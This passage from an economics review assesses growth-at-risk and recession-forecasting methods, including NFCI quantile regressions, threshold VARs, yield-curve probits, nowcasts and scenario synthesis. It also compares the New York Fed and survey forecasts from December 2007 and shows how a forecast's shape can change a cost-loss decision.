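The gains are confined to the lower tail. They are statistically significant at both horizons with the real-time index. None of the changes at the median or the 95 percent quantile is significant. With other starting samples, the real-time index improved the score at the 5 percent quantile by 31 to 56 percent.

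Surprisingly, the real-time index did at least as well as the revised one a year ahead. Amburgey and McCracken suggest that later versions of the index smooth over turning points because they are estimated with data from after those points, while a version compiled just before a recession lacks those data and so keeps more of the signal. They also used probit models to predict recessions. The model with past growth alone soon lost its value as the horizon lengthened, and the one with the revised index lost most of its value after a year, but the one with the real-time index remained informative for nearly two years. They say this contradicts the sceptics.

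However, the benchmark is much weaker than the one the sceptics used. It uses only the latest growth rate, so any information the index carries about employment, orders or housing counts in its favour. It also leaves out past volatility. In Amburgey and McCracken's running totals, the index's advantage in the lower tail built up over the whole period, although some of the largest gains came near recessions. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from calm quarters, when loose conditions raise the 5 percent quantile towards actual growth. A GARCH model could do the same with past growth alone, which may be why the index helps so much here and so little in Brownlees and Souza's comparison.

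These results exclude the pandemic. When Amburgey and McCracken extended the forecasts into 2020 and 2021, the model with the index predicted the lower tail less accurately than the one without it, and lost part of its accumulated lead.

Data revisions also complicate model comparisons, because growth figures change after publication and the apparent ranking of two models may change with them. In simulations where an extra predictor had no value, a test that ignored revisions often had a false positive rate of 20 to 50 percent when the revisions were large, instead of the intended 5 percent. The rate for Amburgey and McCracken's own test, which allows for revisions, was 3 to 14 percent.

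### More predictors and more countries

Both sceptics and defenders had compressed many series into one or two indices, which may discard information that matters for the tail. *Machine-learning Growth at Risk* instead selects predictors for a quantile regression from 111 monthly US series. At each step, the method picks the series most closely related to whether output fell below the 5 percent line, after allowing for the series already chosen and others that closely resemble them. A penalty for complexity then determines how many to keep.

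Adrian and colleagues forecast the 5 percent quantile of industrial production growth one month ahead, from 2006 to October 2024. The table gives the average quantile score, multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random forest, splitting on means | 1.449 |
| Stepwise selection | 1.462 |
| Random forest, splitting on quantiles | 1.480 |
| GARCH | 1.599 |
| Quantile regression with a standard penalty (lasso) | 1.692 |

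Stepwise selection scored 9 percent better than GARCH, but the difference is not statistically significant. Although the comparison scores only the tail, the gain may come from a better prediction of the mean, because the GARCH model predicts the mean from the previous month's growth alone, while stepwise selection can use unemployment claims and housing starts. The comparison does not cover longer horizons or use data as first published.

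Adrian and colleagues chose monthly production over quarterly GDP because selection methods often miss the relevant predictors in small samples, which supports the sceptics. In simulations with 500 observations and 110 candidate predictors, stepwise selection found each of the five relevant ones in about 90 percent of samples. With 100 observations and 220 candidates, roughly the situation for quarterly GDP, it found each in about 10 percent, and the other selection methods did little better. With 100 observations, only about five outcomes fall below the 5 percent quantile.

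It selected series such as unemployment, jobless claims, housing starts and short-term credit spreads, and chose financial series mainly around crises. The NFCI was more closely correlated with the labour-market part of the forecast than with the financial part, which agrees with Plagborg-Møller and colleagues' premise that the index largely reflects the wider economy.

Another way to get more tail observations is to estimate many countries together. Clark, Huber and colleagues do this for 11 advanced economies in *Investigating Growth-at-Risk Using a Multicountry Nonparametric Quantile Factor Model*. For each quantile, they combine a linear response with regression trees and add a common factor, whose variance can change, to capture shocks that hit several countries at once. Over 140 quarters, 11 countries should provide about 77 outcomes below a correct 5 percent quantile, compared with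 seven for one country. The effective number of tail observations is smaller because a global recession produces many of these outcomes together.

The trees improved forecast accuracy, especially in the right tail, and so did information from other countries. For the United States, the estimated effect of financial conditions was nonlinear in the lower tail and closer to linear in the centre of the density. This difference is evidence that the shape depends on financial conditions, but forecasts improved more for unusually good outcomes than for recessions.

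## Forecasts made around recessions, and what their shape is worth to a decision

Average scores over several decades are a poor measure of how a method performed in the few quarters when a warning would have been useful. Studies of turning points examine those quarters directly, comparing the recession probabilities that different methods gave before and during recessions. They also note false alarms.

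### Warnings from financial stress and the yield curve

Alessandri and Mumtaz (2014) made density forecasts of US output and inflation for 1983 to 2012, using VARs with and without regime switching. Their main nonlinear model, a threshold VAR, has one set of coefficients and shock variances for normal times and another for months that follow a reading above an estimated threshold on the Chicago Fed's index of financial conditions. Because the economy can cross the threshold during the forecast period, the density is generally a mixture. They concluded that such models could have given "a credible advance warning" of the 2007–09 recession.

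The published version, *Financial conditions and density forecasts for US output and inflation* (2017), is more cautious. At the end of 2007, the threshold VAR put the probability of a recession in 2008 at 20 percent, compared with 5 percent for a VAR with changing volatility and the same data. But the threshold had not reliably improved forecasts before 2008, so policymakers had no reason to trust the higher number and would probably have ignored it. The forecasts also used revised data. The working paper credited the model's success to changes in how financial shocks spread, whereas the published version found that the crisis regime differs mainly in having larger shocks, much of which a model with stochastic volatility can capture without a threshold.

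Full-sample estimates place the economy in the crisis regime in 1974–75, in the early 1980s, around 1987, and for about two years from 2008. They miss the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 and give a false alarm in 1987.

Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting of Economic Activity*, rely on the yield curve instead. They first estimate the probability of a recession h quarters ahead with a probit model whose only input is the term spread, the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates. They then forecast growth with

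growth(t+h) = a + b × growth(t) + d × P(t, h) + error

where P(t, h) is the recession probability and d is negative. With an invented d of −5, a rise in the probability from 10 to 40 percent would lower the growth forecast by 1.5 points.

Kotchoni and Stevanovic also make one forecast that assumes a recession and another that assumes an expansion. The first sets P to 1 and adds a correction proportional to φ(x)/Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the recession probability and φ is the normal density. The correction accounts for how surprising the recession is. If the yield curve implied only a 5 percent chance of a recession and one comes anyway, a large shock probably caused it and probably hit growth too. The ratio is 2.06 when the recession probability is 5 percent and 0.80 when it is 50 percent. They report these as point forecasts, but a forecaster who put a distribution of errors around each one and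 weighted the two by the recession probability would get a mixture like Forecast A.

The table shows how much their average forecast reduced the mean squared error four quarters ahead, in real-time forecasts from 1981 to 2015 judged against final GDP data.

| Compared with | All quarters | Recession quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 13% | 27% |
| Linear model with the term spread | 12% | 2% |
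| Markov-switching model | 32% | 30% |

The second row shows that almost all the gain over the autoregression in recessions came from including the yield curve, and the nonlinear probability added only 2 percent. There were just 16 recession quarters, and none of the differences in the last column is significant at the 5 percent level. Over the full period, the model did worse than the autoregression at every horizon when judged against first-release GDP figures.

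It timed the 2007–09 recession better than the Markov-switching model did. With data for mid-2006 to the third quarter of 2007, its combined recession probabilities were highest for the first quarter of 2008, one quarter after the official peak in activity. The Markov-switching forecasts did not drop until early 2009, one quarter before the recession ended. But the 2008 date comes from combining six successive sets of forecasts, so nobody could have calculated it in full until late 2007.

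### Recognising a recession that has begun

Knowing that a recession has already started is useful too, since the NBER took until December 2008 to announce the December 2007 peak. Furno and Giannone (2024), in *Nowcasting Recession Risk*, estimate the current month's recession probability on the first business day of the next month. Their logit model uses a survey of manufacturing purchasing managers and a European Central Bank index of financial stress. Adding the stress index to the survey cut the US Brier score from 0.040 to 0.028 in full-sample estimates, and most of the improvement came in recessions.

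They compare the nowcast with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which forecasters give the probability that GDP will fall in the current quarter. To match the survey's timing, the nowcast uses data for only the first month of the quarter. The table gives out-of-sample Brier scores from 1995 to 2021, where lower is better.

| | Nowcast | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| NBER recession, recession quarters | 0.202 | 0.210 |
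| NBER recession, other quarters | 0.006 | 0.023 |
| Fall in GDP, quarters with a fall | 0.356 | 0.283 |
| Fall in GDP, other quarters | 0.014 | 0.036 |

The square root of the Brier score gives the typical size of the error, so the scores can be read as typical probabilities. In expansions, the professional forecasters put the probability at about 15 percent, and the nowcast put it at about 8 percent. In recessions, both gave a little over 50 percent. Furno and Giannone conclude that the two are equally good at detecting downturns and that the forecasters are too pessimistic the rest of the time. The third row does not fit that conclusion, because the forecasters were clearly better in quarters when GDP fell.

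Splitting the score by outcome also creates the forecaster's dilemma, because someone who forecast a recession with certainty every quarter would get a perfect score in recessions. Over all quarters the nowcast does win, by 0.029 to 0.045 for NBER recessions and by 0.048 to 0.061 for falls in GDP. Always forecasting the historical frequency of about 12 percent would score roughly 0.10 for NBER recessions.

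None of these three studies reports a hit rate, because a probability counts as a hit or a false alarm only after someone chooses a threshold. Their descriptions of the estimates still allow a rough comparison.

| | Recessions without a signal | Signals without a recession | Timing in 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold VAR | 1990–91 and 2001 | 1987 | 20 percent for 2008, at the end of 2007 |
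| Yield-curve probit | None | A few | Signals from 2006 |
| Nowcast | None | Most of 2012 | High risk by late 2008 |

Furno and Giannone count the 2012 signal as a strength, because the economy was under strain. But a firm that cut investment in response would have done so unnecessarily. The yield curve gives the longest warning, while the nowcast loses accuracy quickly when they use it to forecast. Professional forecasters have the same difficulty. Kajal Lahiri and George Wang, whom Furno and Giannone cite, found that the survey's probabilities of a fall in GDP were accurate only up to two quarters ahead.

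A recession probability is also only one point on a predictive density. When Furno and Giannone replaced NBER recessions with "GDP lower than two quarters earlier", the resulting US probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the originals. A logit model can estimate this probability directly, without specifying the rest of the density. Someone who needs the probability of a deep slump as well as a mild one has to know more of the distribution.

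### Two forecasts from December 2007

*Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy* (Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) compares two quite different density forecasts from December 2007, the month the NBER later identified as the start of the 2007–09 recession. The New York Fed's staff made one by weighting several scenarios by judgement and combining them. The other is the average density from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The New York Fed supervised the largest banks and dealt daily with financial markets, and its staff wrote that risks to growth had "increased significantly" as credit spreads widened.

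The original forecasts were for growth in average output from 2007 to 2008. On that measure, the New York Fed gave negative growth a probability of about 16.5 percent and the professional forecasters gave it 2.8 percent. Adrian and colleagues used a large VAR to convert both forecasts to growth from the fourth quarter of 2007 to the fourth quarter of 2008. The conversion raises the probability of negative growth, since a slump that develops during the year lowers year-end output more than average output. They then fitted a skewed-t distribution to each converted forecast. The New York Fed's original figures are approximate because Adrian and colleagues used an AI model to read them off a bar chart.

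Adrian and colleagues report the probabilities of negative growth in the table below. The other rows follow from the parameters of their fitted curves.

| | New York Fed staff | Professional forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Probability of growth below 0 | 25% | 7% |
| Probability of growth below −3 | 6% | 0.3% |
| Probability below −3 in a normal density with the same mean and standard deviation | 5% | 0.03% |

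GDP fell by about 2.5 percent over those four quarters. At that outcome, the New York Fed's density was about eight times as high as the professional forecasters'. A normal density with the New York Fed's mean and standard deviation would have been slightly higher still, because the skewed-t moves some probability from moderate slumps to extreme ones. The New York Fed's advantage therefore came from its lower centre and wider spread, which reflected better information about banks and credit markets, rather than from its strong negative skew.

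### Turning scenarios into one density

Central banks often describe risks through scenarios, such as a housing slump or an oil shock, without attaching probabilities to them. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk*, propose a way to combine scenarios into a density:

1. Turn the baseline forecast and each scenario into a density.
2. Form a mixture of these densities, with weights that add up to 1.
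3. Choose the weights that bring the mixture as close as possible to a reference density, such as one from growth-at-risk regressions or a survey.

The first step is necessary because scenarios usually come as single numbers. It uses entropic tilting, which changes the baseline density as little as possible while making it match the scenario's number. If the baseline is normal and the number is a mean, tilting just shifts the curve. If the number is a median, tilting multiplies the density by one constant below that number and by another above it.

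Treating a scenario's forecast as a median can produce a density with an odd shape. The Federal Reserve Board forecast 2008 growth of 1.3 percent in its baseline and −0.4 percent in its "credit crunch" scenario. Treating −0.4 as the median would multiply the density below it by about 8 and the density above it by about a half. The resulting density would drop suddenly at −0.4 and have a peak on each side of the drop, although the scenario provided only one number. For their December 2007 application, Adrian and colleagues instead shifted the whole baseline curve to each scenario's forecast.

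To measure closeness in the third step, they use the expected misclassification rate:

EMR = the integral over y of f(y) × p(y) / (f(y) + p(y))

where f is the mixture and p is the reference density. Suppose an observer sees one outcome and knows only that it was equally likely to come from f or p. If it came from p, the EMR is the probability that the observer gives to f, on average. It equals 0.5 when the two densities are identical and falls towards zero as they separate.

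Applied to the Board's December 2007 scenarios, the method gives very different weights depending on the reference.

| Scenario | Growth in 2008 | Weight, New York Fed reference | Weight, survey reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greater housing correction | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Credit crunch | −0.4 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Stronger domestic demand | 1.7 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| More room to grow | 1.9 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
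| Greater cost pressure | 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Market-based interest rate | 1.6 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

These weights are not the probabilities of the scenarios. The housing correction gets almost no weight because its growth forecast is too close to the baseline to help the mixture match the reference. Many of the weights are equal because the method caps each scenario's weight at the baseline's. This cap can worsen the match. With the survey as the reference, "more room to grow" alone has an EMR of 0.469, better than the mixture's 0.452. Adrian and colleagues note that the weights can be read as probabilities only if all the densities come from one model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping.

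The mixture matched to the New York Fed's forecast gives negative growth a probability of about 21 percent, fairly close to the reference's 25 percent. But it gives growth below −3 percent a probability of only 0.3 percent, compared with 6 percent in the reference. No choice of weights could have closed that gap, because the worst scenario was a fall of 0.4 percent. The mixture also has no second peak, because the credit crunch scenario lies only about 1.5 standard deviations below the baseline.

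A poor match can at least alert staff that their scenarios are too mild. They can then write a more severe scenario or add an artificial "backstop" scenario, which takes the lowest 15 percent quantile and the highest 85 percent quantile among the existing scenarios. In December 2007 the backstop would have ranged from about −1.6 to 3.1 percent, compared with 0.1 to 2.5 percent in the baseline. Adding it widens the mixture but doesn't explain what might go wrong.

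*Optimal Regime-Switching Density Forecasts* (Moramarco, 2021) builds scenarios into a Markov-switching model and chooses the weights from past forecasting performance instead of a reference density. The scenarios come from the Federal Reserve's bank stress tests for 2015 to 2018. In the 2018 test, growth averages 2.1 percent in the baseline scenario, −2.1 percent in the adverse one and −6.3 percent in the severely adverse one. The model uses each of these figures as the long-run average of a regime. Other versions have up to five regimes and estimate the averages from the data. Moramarco combines all the versions, either to maximise past log scores or to make past PITs as uniform as possible.

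Even such extreme regimes do not necessarily produce a two-peaked forecast. The forecasts are for growth over four quarters, and in the stress-test versions 90 percent of current growth carries over to the next quarter. If current growth is 2 percent, next quarter's forecast is about 2.0 percent in the baseline regime and 1.2 percent in the severe one. With shocks of 0.7 points, the typical size under Moramarco's prior, that gap is too small to produce two peaks. The two regimes' forecasts separate only if the economy stays in the same regime for several quarters.

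In forecasts from 1978 to mid-2017, the combinations chosen to make the probability integral transforms uniform passed every calibration test. None of the simpler benchmarks passed them all. The combinations hardly improved the log scores, however, and a single-regime model with Student's t shocks, re-estimated on recent data, assigned slightly higher density to the outcomes on average than the combinations did.

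The stress-test scenarios also gained weight late. In the combination chosen by log score, their weight started to rise in 2007 but peaked at 61 percent in 2010, after the recession had ended, because the method bases its weights on the previous ten years of forecasts. The Federal Reserve wrote these scenarios between 2014 and 2018 with the financial crisis in mind, so nobody could have used them to forecast it.

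### The recession that did not come

Many forecasters expected a US recession in 2022 or 2023, but the NBER dated none, and revised GDP does not meet the two-quarter rule either. The yield curve inverted in late 2022, so any model based on the term spread alone would have given a high recession probability. But financial conditions, as measured by the NFCI, stayed looser than average, and a growth-at-risk regression based on that index would have shown much less risk.

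One false alarm is weak evidence against a forecaster. Suppose one forecaster put the probability of recession at 60 percent and another put it at 15 percent. If no recession comes, the second gave the actual outcome a probability 2.1 times as high as the first did (85 percent against 40 percent). If a recession comes, the first gave it a probability 4 times as high as the second did. High probabilities in several consecutive quarters add little evidence either way, because they all concern the same possible recession.

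The episode is not evidence against two-peaked forecasts either. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2022 put a 60 percent probability on a recession, with mean growth of −1.5 percent and a standard deviation of 1.5, and 40 percent on an expansion, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is then 0.1 percent. The economy grew by about 3 percent in 2023, and at that value the two-peaked density is 1.8 times as high as a normal density with the same mean and variance. The recession probability was too high in hindsight, but the normal density would have done worse because it puts so much probability on growth near zero.

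### Official risk estimates

Since 2023, the New York Fed has published Outlook-at-Risk, which gives distributions for growth, unemployment and inflation over the next year, centred on consensus forecasts. The Federal Reserve Board's staff have had a similar estimate since 2017, but the Board waits five years to release the briefing book that contains it. The International Monetary Fund introduced growth-at-risk estimates for 21 economies in 2017.

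Official estimates of the same economy can differ considerably. Adrian and colleagues fitted curves to the December 2018 figures for growth over 2019. The curve for Outlook-at-Risk, which the New York Fed calculated retrospectively, implies a 10 percent chance of negative growth, while the curve for the Board's estimate implies about 1 percent. Outlook-at-Risk reports quantiles only from 10 to 90 percent, so the probability of growth below −3 percent, about 1.7 percent in the fitted curve, depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the tail.

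Central bank staff do not treat these estimates as final. In July 2019, the Board's staff judged that risks were tilted to the downside even though their one-year estimate was "not unusually wide or skewed". During the pandemic, they suspended a two-year version because they considered its distributions unreliable.

The NFCI gives a rough indication of near-term risk as of mid-2026. In early June, the index was looser than average. If current growth is at its average, the skewed-t model of Adrian, Sasaki and Wang would then give a less than 5 percent chance of negative growth over the next year. But the work on longer horizons links loose conditions to more risk later.

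More central banks are publishing scenarios. A survey of 25 of them, which Adrian and colleagues cite, found that the share using scenario analysis rose from about 25 percent before the pandemic to about 45 percent in 2025. The Bank of Canada published two scenarios in April 2025 without saying which was more likely, and the Bank of England replaced its baseline with three in April 2026. Readers can see from such scenarios what a slump would look like, but they need a probability to decide whether to prepare for one.

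### When the shape changes the decision

Suppose a precaution costs C and avoids a loss of L if growth falls below −3 percent. A bank might hold extra capital, for example, or a government might prepare an emergency programme. If the probability of such a slump is p, the precaution saves p × L on average, so it pays when

p > C/L

This ratio also gives the threshold that the turning-point studies lack. A user with a low ratio should act on small probabilities and accept many false alarms.

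If a precaution costs 5 a year (C) and prevents a loss of 100 (L) when growth falls below −3 percent, the ratio C/L is 0.05. The precaution is then justified under Forecast A, which gives such growth a probability of 7.4 percent, but not under Forecast B, which gives it 2.5 percent, although both forecasts have the same mean and variance. If A is correct, a bank that relied on B would lose an average of 7.4 a year, which is 2.4 more than the precaution costs. If B is correct, a bank that relied on A would spend 5 a year to avoid an average loss of 2.5.

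The two forecasts lead to different decisions only when the ratio lies between their probabilities.

| Event | Forecast A | Forecast B | Ratios at which the decisions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth below 0 | 19.5% | 25.6% | 0.195 to 0.256 |
| Growth below −1 | 16.8% | 13.8% | 0.138 to 0.168 |
| Growth below −3 | 7.4% | 2.5% | 0.025 to 0.074 |

For growth below −3 percent, a precaution with a ratio of 0.02 is worth taking under both forecasts, and one with a ratio of 0.10 is worth taking under neither. For growth below about −0.6 percent, A and B give the same probability, so the shape does not affect the decision at any ratio. For growth below zero, the bell curve justifies more caution than the other forecast.

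The shape is also irrelevant for some kinds of loss. If the loss is linear in growth, only the mean matters. If it is proportional to the squared distance of growth from a target, only the mean and variance matter. The shape matters more when losses begin at a threshold and grow with the depth of the slump. For example, if the loss is zero until growth falls below −3 percent and then rises in proportion to the shortfall, the average loss is about 3.6 times as large under A as under B.

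Changes in the mean can matter as much as changes in the shape. If the mean of Forecast B fell from 1.5 to below about 0.8 percent, with the same standard deviation, its probability of growth below −3 percent would rise above 5 percent and the precaution would be justified. The same was true of the December 2007 forecasts. At a ratio of 0.05, the New York Fed's density justified acting, because it put the probability at about 6 percent. A normal density with the same mean and standard deviation put it at about 5 percent, so acting and not acting were about equally good. The professional forecasters' density and the mixture of the Board's scenarios both put it at 0.3 percent, far too low to justify acting. Growth over the four quarters of 2008 was about −2.5 percent, so the precaution would have counted as a false alarm for that year, although output continued to fall into 2009.

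In practice, a policymaker does not know whether Forecast A or B describes the economy better, so the right probability to use is an average of 7.4 and 2.5 percent, weighted by how plausible each forecast seems. At a ratio of 0.05, the precaution is worth taking only if the policymaker is at least 51 percent confident in Forecast A.
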